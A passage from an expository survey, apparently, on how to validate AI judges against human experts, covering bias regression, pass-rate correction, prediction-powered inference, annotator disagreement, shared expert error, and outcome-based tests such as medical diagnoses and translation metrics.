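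The alt-test assumes that the other annotators are, as a group, a good guide to the truth. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under their test gives the annotators' mean score or their majority label. A judge that is right where the whole panel is wrong will therefore lose on that item. If the annotators are weak, a mediocre judge can beat them easily. For this reason, Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well their annotators agree and, when agreement is low, to use more items and an allowance below 0.1.

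### Modelling each grader's habits

Some of the distance between a judge and an expert isn't random. One grader may be harsher than another, or may favour long answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Skewed Score* handles this with a regression that includes human and AI graders together. It models scores as a function of who graded the item and what the item was like, including its length and which model wrote it. In a simplified form, grader $g$'s score for item $i$ could be

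$$e_{ig} = q_i + s_g + b_g L_i + \text{error}$$

where $q_i$ is the item's quality, $s_g$ is the grader's leniency, $L_i$ is the item's length and $b_g$ is the effect of length on this grader. The institute's version is a Bayesian generalised linear model. "Generalised" means that it can also handle choices between two answers, and "Bayesian" here means that each effect comes with a range of plausible values.

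The regression helps a developer decide what to fix. If a judge gives every item 0.10 more than the experts do, this adds 0.01 to its squared distance, and subtracting 0.10 from each score removes the problem. If the judge adds 0.03 for every extra hundred words, subtracting a constant won't help, and its scores will favour wordy models over terse ones. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of framework to estimate and reduce such biases while answering the evaluation's main question, such as which model is more capable.

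The regression can only reveal biases towards properties that the researchers thought to record. The regression also uses human scores as the standard, so if experts undervalue long answers and the judge scores them correctly, it will still show a length bias in the judge.

### Correcting a pass rate

Developers often care more about how many of a system's answers are good than about any single score. They can correct that count for the judge's mistakes without finding out which answers it misjudged.

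Let $q_1$ be the share of good answers that the judge passes, and $q_0$ the share of bad answers that it fails. If a share $\theta$ of the answers are good, the judge's expected pass rate is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges, using the example of a judge that passes 90% of good answers and fails 70% of bad ones. If half of a system's answers are good, the judge passes 60% of them, and the correction recovers the true rate: (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.50. If 90% of another system's answers are good, the judge passes 84%. The judge therefore overrates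 the weaker system and underrates the stronger one, shrinking the true 40-point gap between them to 24.

Real judges can be more lopsided. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from a centre at the National University of Singapore, tested 14 models as judges of feedback. The models recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with rates of 96% and 25% would pass about 86% of the feedback from a system whose feedback is valid half the time, and about 92% from one whose feedback is valid 80% of the time.

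The correction makes the estimate less precise, because the developer has to estimate the two error rates from expert labels. Suppose the developer has 200 labels, half on good answers and half on bad ones, and uses the judge from the first example. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the corrected estimate of 50% has a margin of error of about 9 points. If the developer ignored the judge and had experts label 200 random answers from the system, the margin would be about 7 points.

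Lee and colleagues worked out when the judge is worth using. For a judge that is equally accurate, at rate $q$, on good and bad answers, with unlimited verdicts and a large set of labels, the corrected estimate is at least as precise as expert labels alone if

$$\theta(1 - \theta) \ge \frac{q(1 - q)}{(2q - 1)^2}$$

$q$ has to be at least 0.854 when half the answers are good, and about 0.93 when 90% are. In the version they presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Lee and colleagues placed current judges on this map using Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. No judge had reached the region where it would beat human labels alone, although stronger judges came closer. Some of the shortfall may come from the votes, since a careless vote makes a correct judge look wrong.

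The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the new answers as on the labelled ones, but it allows the share of good answers to change. This is an advantage over prediction-powered inference (PPI), a popular alternative that takes the judge's pass rate and adds the average difference between expert and judge on the labelled items. Suppose half the answers in the labelled set are good. The example judge overstates the pass rate there by 10 points, so PPI subtracts 10 points. On a new system with 90% good answers, the judge's pass rate is 84%. PPI lowers this to 74%, while the error-rate correction raises it to 90%.

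The error rates may change, for example if the new answers are longer. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate rates for short and long answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the error rates into its estimate and can let them vary between kinds of output.

### How many labels a judge can save

When the labelled items are a random sample of the answers under test, PPI is the more precise method. Its best version weights the judge's verdicts according to how well they track the experts', and with the ideal weight it is never less precise than expert labels alone. For the example judge, with 200 expert labels, unlimited verdicts and half the answers good, the margins are:

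| Method | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±6.9 points |
| Error-rate correction | ±8.9 points |
| PPI with the best weight | ±5.5 points |

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that no unbiased method can do better than this last one with pass-or-fail scores and random sampling. The gain depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. With unlimited verdicts, $n$ expert labels do the work of

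$$\frac{n}{1 - \rho^2}$$

labels. The example judge has a $\rho^2$ of 0.375, so its 200 labels are worth 320.

Their main result is a limit on judges that are no better than the system they test. If the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the system's answers are good, then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most double the value of the expert labels, however many verdicts it gives.

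Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a judge wrongly fails 5 of the good answers and wrongly passes 5 of the bad ones. The judge agrees with the experts 90% of the time and reports the correct pass rate of 90%, but it catches only half of the bad answers. The squared correlation between its scores and the experts' scores, $\rho^2$, is about 0.2, so combining its scores with 200 expert labels gives about the same precision as 250 expert labels alone. If the judge instead catches all 10 bad answers but wrongly fails 10 good ones, agreement is still 90% and half of its rejections are wrong, but the same 200 labels now give the precision of about 360.

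A judge with high agreement can still rank systems wrongly. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85% agreement could overstate one system's score by 15 points and understate another's by 15. Without further assumptions, it can reliably rank only systems whose true scores are more than 30 points apart.

The experiments used leading models of 2024 as judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench. The gains mostly stayed below the theoretical limit. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the value of the labels more than doubled only when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

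The limit of two depends on judging being about as hard as the task itself. That is a reasonable assumption for a multiple-choice exam, where a judge has to know the answer. Checking whether a poem follows a rhyme scheme is much easier than writing a good poem, so a judge could save far more expert labels there. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system under test, the limit for PPI rises from two to four. The result also depends on the expert labels being correct, so any noise in them would need to be corrected first.

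### Which items to send to experts

A developer who can afford only a few more expert labels may waste some by choosing the items on which the judge seems least certain. Some of those items look uncertain because the experts disagree. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) splits the variance of a new expert score into three parts. More labels reduce the judge's uncertainty about the experts' average score, but not the expert's own inconsistency or lasting differences between experts.

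Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people for whether one sentence follows from the other. Collecting more labels for the tenth of items with the highest estimated ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for the tenth with the highest total uncertainty. Choosing the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3, so estimating ignorance added little on this dataset. The judge's own confidence was no use, averaging above 90 out of 100 even though the judge's errors were about three times as large as sampling noise would explain.

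Repeat ratings by the same expert are needed to separate that expert's inconsistency from lasting differences between experts, but most datasets have only one rating per expert for each item. This distinction affects how to interpret an average. The four experts who scored the poverty critique still disagreed after discussing it, which looks more like a lasting difference than inconsistency. Their mean score is 0.63, which none of them gave.

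## The view that some items have no single right score

Another view is that the experts' scores of 0.35 and 0.78 for the poverty critique can both be right, because the item and the rubric allow more than one careful answer. If so, a single reference score misrepresents what the experts think, and the test can penalise a judge for a defensible answer.

### Human label variation

This view grew out of research on much simpler tasks. In natural language inference, a rater reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The traditional way to handle disagreement follows a method that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, which estimates how often each rater errs and assumes that every item has one true label. In 2019 Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski collected about 50 ratings for each of several hundred sentence pairs. The disagreements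 persisted as they added raters and context, and on some pairs the ratings formed two separate clusters, which random errors around one true answer would not usually produce.

Barbara Plank, a computational linguist, named this disagreement among annotators "human label variation" in 2022. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) contrasts the two research goals that follow from this work, which are to recover a hidden true label and to describe how a population of people would label the item. Researchers who pursue the second sometimes call themselves perspectivists. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of their methods, traces disagreement to the annotators, the data and the task, and finds that researchers have neglected the task.

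Human raters often disagree in the datasets that developers use to check AI judges. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed three benchmarks of software engineering work. In one, six people rated the messages that programmers attach to code changes, on a scale from 0 to 4. All six gave the same score for how well the message described the change in only 8.5% of cases, and their highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart in nearly half. The usual test would still reduce each message's six scores to their median.

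### Letting raters mark every acceptable answer

Guerdan and colleagues use the term "rating indeterminacy" for items with more than one correct rating. An item may lack the context needed to tell whether a remark is an insult or a joke between friends. The property being rated may be vague, as "helpful" is, or people may disagree about it.

They mainly object to forced choice, in which each rater has to pick one option. They propose response sets instead, in which each rater marks every option they find reasonable. Suppose ten people rate whether the comment "Nice driving, grandma" is toxic. When they have to choose, seven answer No and three answer Yes. When they can mark both, four of the seven who answered No also mark Yes, and the other six don't change their answers. Yes and No now have seven marks each.

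The two ways of asking allow four ways of combining the answers, and each suits a different measure of agreement.

| Way of combining ratings | Reference for this comment | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Most common single answer | No | Exact match, kappa |
| Share of raters choosing each answer | Yes 30%, No 70% | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
| Set of acceptable answers | Yes and No | Coverage |
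| Share of raters accepting each answer | Yes 70%, No 70% | Squared error on each option |

Suppose one judge finds only No reasonable, while a second finds both answers reasonable and says Yes when it has to choose. Under the standard test, the first judge is right and the second is wrong. But the second judge is closer to the shares of raters who accept each answer, with a squared error of 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, compared with 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 for the first. A website that hides any comment that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic should hide this one, and only the second judge would do so.

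The two judges differ partly in how they choose when two answers seem fine. Guerdan and colleagues describe this choice with a simple model. Let $\theta$ be the share of raters who would hold each response set after careful thought. A matrix $E$ describes the slips raters make, and a matrix $F$ describes how they choose one option from their set. The votes that researchers see under forced choice are then

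$$o = F E\,\theta$$

Many values of $\theta$ can produce the same votes. A 7–3 vote against "toxic" could come from the ten people above, or from ten people who each find only one answer reasonable. A researcher can't find out which is true by collecting more forced-choice votes. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice measures rank judges in the same order as response-set measures only under a strong condition that rarely holds in practice.

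### The judge in fourth place

To see how much this matters, Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks covering properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They used each measure of agreement to select a judge, then checked how well that judge did two jobs. In content filtering, the judge should block the same outputs that people would. In prevalence estimation, it should report the right share of outputs with some property, such as toxicity.

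The judge chosen by standard forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than the judge chosen using response sets. In the example on Guerdan and colleagues' project page, the standard method ranks the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, fourth.

An important weakness of this result is that the existing datasets contained only forced-choice human ratings, so the researchers didn't know which other answers people would have accepted. They assumed that some fraction of raters who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one (4/7 for the comment about grandma), and repeated the analysis for a range of fractions. They took the range from the AI judges, which they could ask for both forced choices and response sets. For rating the fluency of summaries, the fraction ran from 0.10 to 0.53 depending on the model. The experiment is strong evidence that the standard method can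 pick a bad judge, but how much a real project would lose depends on how people would fill in response sets.

A developer can choose the wrong judge even when the human ratings hide no second answers. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier, eight-model version of the paper, gives an example from the same fluency task. GPT-3.5 Turbo came closest to the human votes by one version of Kullback–Leibler divergence, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

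Guerdan and colleagues recommend removing indeterminacy where possible, for example by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters exactly when to use it. LMCA's rubric similarly has experts score a critique against the plausible reading of the position on which the critique does worst. Where indeterminacy remains, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting response sets. In their experiments, about 100 items with both forced-choice ratings and response sets were enough to correct a larger set of forced-choice ratings.

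For yes-or-no questions, response sets may be easier for raters, who don't have to settle on a single answer. When there are many options, response sets probably take longer to fill in. The framework covers only a fixed list of options, so it doesn't apply directly to scores between 0 and 1 like those in LMCA.

### Experts split between 0.1 and 0.9

Suppose half of the experts score a critique 0.1 and the other half 0.9. If a judge says $x$, its average squared error against the experts is

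$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x - 0.1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x - 0.9)^2 = (x - 0.5)^2 + 0.16$$

The best answer is therefore 0.5, with an error of 0.16. A judge that says 0.9 agrees completely with half of the experts, but its error is 0.32. The test has rewarded the judge for a score that no expert holds. (A judge can also gain by answering near the middle when it is merely unsure of the experts' score, even if they all agree.)

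An editor who has to rank a pile of critiques might want the average score. But a critique that divided the experts can have the same average as one they all scored 0.5, and most people would treat the two differently. The one they agreed on is mediocre, while the one that divided them either refutes the position or misses the point, depending on something the experts dispute.

One solution is to have the judge report a distribution of scores and to measure its distance from the experts' distribution. One such measure is earth mover's distance, which is how far the scores would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose half the experts give an item 0.1 and half give it 0.9. A judge that reports the same split has a distance of 0. A judge that always says 0.5 has a distance of 0.4, because every score has to move by 0.4. A judge that always says 0.9 also has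 a distance of 0.4, because half of its scores have to move by 0.8, so saying 0.5 no longer gives a judge an advantage.

A judge could also report its mean score with a warning that experts will probably disagree. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) tries to predict disagreement in ratings of offensive language from the text alone. It treats the variance of the ratings and the presence of opposed stances as separate targets. Ratings can have moderate variance because everyone is near the middle, or because a few people strongly reject what most accept.

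### Experts split 6 to 4

Labels raise the same problem. Suppose six of ten experts pass an answer and four fail it. One judge always gives the majority label, PASS. Another outputs probabilities of 60% for PASS and 40% for FAIL, and when it must give a single label, it draws one at random with those probabilities.

| Measure | Always PASS | 60% PASS, 40% FAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the majority label | 100% | 60% |
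| Matches a randomly chosen expert | 60% | 52% |
| Squared error of its stated chance of PASS, against a random expert | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Manhattan distance from the experts' distribution | 0.8 | 0 |

Manhattan distance adds up the gaps in probability over the labels. The judge that ignores the minority scores better on the first two measures, and the one that describes the experts accurately scores better on the last two. The second judge could get a perfect score on the first measure by always giving its most likely label, but then no one could tell from its labels alone that the experts were split.

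Kullback–Leibler divergence has a trap here. In one direction it averages, over the experts' votes, the logarithm of the experts' share divided by the judge's probability:

$$\sum_k h_k \log \frac{h_k}{j_k}$$

The judge that always answers PASS gives FAIL a probability of 0, though 40% of experts chose it, so its divergence is infinite. Swapping the two distributions in the formula reduces this judge's divergence to about 0.51. Guerdan and colleagues' project page now recommends Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version that stays finite, for developers who have only forced-choice ratings and can't collect more.

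Which judge is better depends on what it is used for. A company that will publish every answer most experts would pass needs only the majority label. But if the company wants to know how many users will be unhappy, a judge that passes all of 100 such answers would lead it to badly underestimate the number.

Matching a distribution also takes far more expert time than matching an average. If ten experts vote 6–4 to pass an answer, the true share of experts who would pass it could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. In Lail's data on sentence pairs, even two groups of 50 people labelling the same pair differed by a Manhattan distance of 0.158 on average. Over half the arguments in LMCA have only one rating, so they have no spread to match.

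### Judges trained on the spread of ratings

Several teams have nevertheless trained judges to match the whole distribution of human ratings. *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) trains a model to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predicted ratings and people's actual ratings. Items usually have only a few human ratings, which makes the observed distribution unreliable, so the method perturbs it during training to keep the judge from fitting its noise. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) learns small corrections to the judge's internal activations without changing its weights. Its tests cover four judges and 14 sets of ratings, including items for which the method sees no human ratings.

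A simpler option is to keep an ordinary judge but score it against each rater separately. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) does this with five annotators and 120 pairs of answers, which gives 600 individual verdicts. A judge then gets partial credit for agreeing with a minority. But as the 6–4 example shows, it still scores highest by giving the most common verdict on each item.

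### Whether AI judges know where people disagree

A judge that predicts the majority opinion well may still fail to predict which items people disagree on. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2026) tested how well models predict disagreement on three tasks, using 60 combinations of model size, prompting method and other settings. Models did worse when they used the kind of reasoning that developers train by rewarding answers a program can check, mostly in fields such as mathematics. A plausible explanation is that such training teaches a model to settle on one answer. Simple step-by-step prompting, however, helped models trained on human preferences.

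*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* uses two tests because a model can pass one and fail the other. If a share $p$ of people would give a label, the variance of their answers is $p(1-p)$. The first test checks whether the model's predicted variance rises and falls with the human variance across items. The second checks how close the predicted shares are to the real ones. If people split 60–40 and the model predicts 40–60, it gets the variance right, at 0.24, but the majority wrong.

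*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar failure when models label the emotions in a text. Pooling several models doesn't fully solve the problem. *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation* (2026) found that groups of models could produce label distributions similar to people's, but with patterns of disagreement peculiar to the models.

Some results are more encouraging. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) let models answer "Unknown/Hard to Say" to questions about court opinions. Models were less certain on questions where the three human annotators agreed less. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagreed with one another much more on texts that divided people and that, for most models, small changes to the prompt were more likely to change the answer on those texts. Models also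 agreed less with a held-out person on these texts, but this is weaker evidence, since even a perfect judge's answer would often differ from one person's when people are split.

So models' hesitation carries information about where people disagree, but models are bad at turning it into accurate percentages. The link also varies with the quality being scored. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) found that, for summaries, the items models found hard were often not the ones people found hard. Models had most of the extra difficulty when judging consistency with the source text, while people had most of it when judging coherence.

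### Carelessness, vague rubrics and real disagreement

A spread of ratings doesn't show, however, that every rating is defensible. Suppose half of a panel of students were persuaded by the weak critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument and scored it 0.9, while the other half scored it 0. The critique contains a plain logical mistake, so the right score is about 0, but a judge that reported the split would match the panel perfectly. A judge that learns to match the spread of people's ratings will also reproduce their mistakes.

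Repeat ratings can help identify carelessness. Suppose two panels each split evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, which gives a variance of 0.16. In the first, each expert gives the same score again a month later, so all of the variance comes from lasting differences between experts. In the second, each expert picks 0.1 or 0.9 at random every time, so all of it comes from inconsistency. Telling the panels apart takes a second round of ratings. Even then, a consistent score isn't necessarily defensible, because experts might make the same logical mistake again.

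Lail's method doesn't make this distinction and only separates the experts' variance as a whole from the judge's ignorance. Lail tested it on a task with known answers, in which a judge read descriptions of 500 three-sided dice and predicted the rolls. The spread of a die's rolls stood in for expert disagreement. The method's estimate of disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the true spread and −0.12 with the judge's error. Its estimate of the judge's ignorance had a correlation of 0.66 with the error and 0.08 with the true spread. As the method received more rolls, estimated ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while estimated disagreement stayed close to its true value. The judge's stated confidence was not a useful guide to its ignorance, since it averaged about 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and about 15 when the description contained nearly all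 of it.

A vague rubric can also make people disagree about an item they see in the same way. *JudgeProfile* (2026) studied 21 pairs of responses on which people disagreed about the winner. Seven raters agreed on the overall winner only 57.6% of the time, but they agreed on particular attributes 92.8% of the time. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how to weigh the attributes, which a rubric could settle by fixing the weights. Fixed weights wouldn't settle disagreements about the attributes themselves. When AI judges in the same study chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time.

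Sometimes only one of the scoring options is vague. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, 63% of the annotators' disagreements were between a tie and a definite preference. When both annotators preferred one answer, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. A clearer definition of a tie might remove many of the disagreements over ties without changing anyone's opinion of the answers.

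Developers can use AI models to find where a rubric needs work. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) had three models from different companies label 825 utterances that experts had already labelled, and found that accuracy was lower where the models disagreed more. The project used such disagreements to choose which cases experts should examine when revising the labelling instructions. Asking one model to imitate different experts, with their dissertations in the prompt, produced much less variation than using models from different companies.

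Looking only at contested items can easily make a judge seem better than the human raters. Some items are contested because one rater made a mistake, and these mistakes lower the raters' scores but not the score of a judge whose ratings weren't used to select the items. He et al. showed this by treating a human rater as the judge. On code summaries with contested ratings, GPT-4-turbo had seemed better than people at judging whether a summary covered the content, but the held-out human showed the same apparent advantage. Over all items, the best judge from each original study scored below a comparable human.

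Treating all disagreement as legitimate also makes the test too easy. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a version of the alt-test for datasets in which annotators don't share items, is easier for the judge to pass when people disagree more. A judge that answered at random sometimes passed when agreement between humans was below 0.1, where 0 is chance level, but never when it was above 0.1. The paper recommends using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

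Often the best evidence that a disagreement is real is that it follows a division between groups. In *Jury Duty*, Joty (2026) collected ratings of images of food, fashion and architecture from people in the United States and mainland China. Each group was consistent within itself, with reliabilities of 0.86 and 0.74, but the correlation between the two groups' ratings was −0.12. Careless raters wouldn't produce that pattern. Joty deliberately included items that would split the groups, so the correlation doesn't describe ordinary images. The six AI judges in the study tended to avoid low scores, which automatically brought them closer to the more lenient Chinese group.

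Joty recommends reporting a judge's closeness to each group separately. A pooled test mostly rewards agreement with the larger group. In simulations for *AltRA-Test*, two groups each had their own correct label for every item. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed, but one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool.

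## The view that judges should be tested on outcomes and consistency

In the early 1980s, most specialists believed that stress and stomach acid caused ulcers. Two doctors in Australia, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, correctly proposed that a bacterium caused most of them, and won a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2005. If someone in 1983 had tested an AI judge of research proposals against the scores of leading stomach specialists, the judge would have matched their scores most closely by marking the bacterium idea down. The specialists largely agreed with one another, so the spread of their scores would not have revealed the mistake.

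Some researchers conclude that a judge needs tests that don't depend on expert opinion. They compare its verdicts with what later happened, with provable answers, or with the judge's other verdicts.

### Shared error

The true-score model counts any bias that all experts share as part of the true score. To see what this hides, split the true score in two:

$$e_{ij} = q_i + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

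Here $q_i$ is the item's real quality, $b_i$ is the error that every expert makes on that item, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is one expert's private noise, with variance $\sigma^2$. The mean of $m$ experts' scores is

$$r_i = q_i + b_i + \bar{\varepsilon}_i$$

Averaging cuts the variance of the noise to $\sigma^2/m$, but it leaves $b_i$ as it was, because every expert has the same one.

Now take an accurate judge that always reports $q_i$, and a copying judge that reports $q_i + b_i$. Writing $\sigma_b^2$ for the average of $b_i^2$, their squared distances to the reference score are

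$$E[(q - r)^2] = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m} \qquad\qquad E[(q + b - r)^2] = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

The copying judge always does better on this test, by $\sigma_b^2$. Suppose the experts' private noise has a variance of 0.02, and their shared error is typically 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so $\sigma_b^2$ is 0.01.

| Experts averaged | Copying judge | Accurate judge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
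| 1 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 3 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 11 |

A developer with 20 experts will be more confident in the copying judge, which is the wrong choice, than a developer with one expert. The copying judge's lead in squared distance stays at 0.01, but the noise shrinks as experts are added.

The copying judge can add mistakes of its own and still score better than the accurate judge on this test. If its private noise has a variance of 0.009, its squared distance to the mean of 20 experts is 0.010, slightly less than the accurate judge's 0.011. But its squared distance to the truth is 0.019, compared with 0 for the accurate judge.

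Agreement among the experts doesn't show whether they share an error. If real quality has a variance of 0.05 across items and is unrelated to the shared error, two experts' scores have a correlation of 0.06/0.08 = 0.75. The correlation would be the same with no shared error and a quality variance of 0.06.

Most judges are neither perfectly accurate nor perfect copies. Suppose a judge copies a fraction $\lambda$ of the shared error and has private noise with variance $v$:

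$$\text{distance to experts} = (1-\lambda)^2\sigma_b^2 + v + \frac{\sigma^2}{m} \qquad \text{distance to truth} = \lambda^2\sigma_b^2 + v$$

Reducing $v$ brings a judge closer to both the expert scores and the truth. A new model that cuts $v$ from 0.06 to 0.01 gets closer to the truth even if it goes from copying none of the shared error to copying all of it. The objection is therefore weak when expert scores are used to weed out bad judges. It gets stronger as judges improve, because once $v$ is small, most of the remaining improvement on the test comes from raising $\lambda$, which moves the judge away from the truth.

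The argument depends on the size of $\sigma_b^2$, which nobody can estimate from expert scores alone because the scores contain $q_i$ and $b_i$ only as the sum $q_i + b_i$.

### Physicians against known diagnoses

Medicine is one of the few fields where researchers can measure how far experts are from the truth, because later tests often show whether a diagnosis was right. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that has a language model play a panel of physicians. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system decides what to ask the patient, then which tests to order, and revises its hypotheses as it goes.

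EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a different study that found a smaller gap in emergency medicine. An OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%.

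MAI-DxO diagnoses patients rather than grading work, but a diagnosis is a label, so a developer without the known diagnoses could have tested it by how often it agreed with physicians. If a physician is right on 36 cases out of 100 and a system is right on 83, they can agree on at most 53: the 36 that the physician gets right, plus the 17 that the system gets wrong if both make identical mistakes on them. A system that copied all of the physician's diagnoses would be right on only 36 cases, but it would score far higher on this test because it would agree with the physician on all 100.

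This clearly shows that a panel of experts can be outperformed, but not how much of their error was shared. If the physicians' wrong answers were scattered over many diseases, their most common answer might be right far more often than any one physician. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier version of the study, has the kind of data that could show whether this happened. Its 21 physicians gave 764 diagnoses on 56 cases, or nearly 14 per case. Their average accuracy was 19.9%, and the best reached 41%.

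The physicians were also all generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. In the earlier version they couldn't look anything up, because the cases are published online. The rise from 22% to 36% with reference materials suggests that conditions matter a lot. Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians, not teams of specialists, who might have done much better. But the experts who grade AI output often work under similar limits. The physicians in the earlier version spent an average of 11.8 minutes on a case, about as long as LMCA's raters spend on a short critique.

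The researchers still needed expert opinion here. Two doctors may describe the same disease in different words, so someone has to decide whether an answer matches the published diagnosis. Nori and colleagues had an AI judge, OpenAI's o3, rate each answer from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counted as correct. To check the judge, they had physicians grade 56 of the AI system's diagnoses and 56 human ones. Agreement between the judge and the physicians, measured by kappa, was 0.70 on the AI's diagnoses and 0.87 on the human ones. They disagreed on five diagnoses in all, and on four of those the physicians thought the judge had been too strict.

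Nori and colleagues validated their judge by how closely it matched experts, though the same test would have misled them about the diagnostic system. The test is much more trustworthy for the judge because the question is easier. A physician who could never have worked out that a patient had a rare infection can still tell whether two names refer to the same infection. Testing against a known outcome still relies on expert opinion, but the experts can be asked a question they are unlikely to get wrong together.

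### Better than the experts, or only different

When an AI judge disagrees with experts, its scores may reflect something the experts missed or the judge's own quirks. It is hard to tell which without known answers.

Machine translation researchers ran into this problem when their automatic metrics began to agree with human raters better than other humans did. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) used seven test sets from the WMT competitions and related work. They took ratings from one set of experienced annotators as the reference and ranked the other human evaluators and the metrics together by how closely they matched it. In 2020, other people who followed the same detailed rating procedure consistently ranked near the top. In the 2023 and 2024 sets, most of the human evaluators ranked below several metrics.

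On English–German translations from 2023, for example, one metric put pairs of translations in the same order as the reference 62.5% of the time. The three other sets of human ratings made with the same procedure managed 46.7%, 57.7% and 58.4%. (That comparison covers only 145 source texts, so the exact figures are shaky.)

Proietti and colleagues don't conclude that the metrics are better evaluators, because a metric could also rank highly by resembling the particular people who made the reference ratings. They point to a 2024 metric that reached exceptionally high agreement after its developers optimised it to match the raters. In the notation above, a high rank could come from a low $v$ or from a $\lambda$ close to 1. They also suspect that one of their measures favours metrics because metrics give fine-grained scores, while people use a few round numbers.

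In the most worrying result from Proietti and colleagues, a metric that assesses only fluency tied with a human evaluator at ranking translation systems and beat that evaluator at ranking individual translations. A metric that doesn't measure whether a translation has the right meaning can't be a good judge of translation, so closeness to the reference overstates its ability, at least in this case. Proietti and colleagues take this result as a sign that the test sets are too easy and that the translations differ mainly in small matters of fluency.

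They recommend harder texts, texts from fields the metrics weren't trained on, and more ratings per translation. More ratings would reduce noise, but only the other two could expose a metric that has learned the raters' shared habits. Earlier work has shown that some metrics overlook a wrong number or a wrong gender. Researchers can plant such errors, so they know which translation is worse without asking anyone. A judge that is better than the experts should catch planted errors that the experts miss. In a later thesis, *Towards better measurement of progress in machine translation*, Proietti (2026) works on benchmarks that stay difficult as systems improve, and on metrics that compare two translations directly, which are more accurate when both are good.

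Planted errors work less well for philosophy. It is easy to insert a false premise into a critique, and a good judge should notice it. The same method can't reliably test whether a judge recognizes deep insight, because nobody can be sure that an insight they insert is deep.

### What happened to the research

Research proposals usually have later outcomes, such as whether a journal accepts the resulting paper and whether other researchers cite it.

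Citation speed, the rate at which a paper gains citations, is the easiest of these outcomes to measure because anyone can count citations without asking an expert. A developer can remove the results from a set of papers, have a judge rank the ideas, and compare that ranking with the papers' citation speeds. Leading models of late 2025 were poor at predicting citation speed, but this doesn't clearly show that they were poor at judging ideas, because citations depend on much besides an idea's quality. A training method that thousands of people can try the same week will collect more citations than a careful study showing that a popular method doesn't work. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, add that citations take years to accumulate and reflect the prestige of the journal and the authors' networks.

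Gong and colleagues prefer to use the decisions of journals. They took recent articles in eight social sciences and reduced each to a short pitch containing only the research question and the theory. A model then had to predict which of four tiers the journal belonged to, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. In management, where they also recruited people, the results were:

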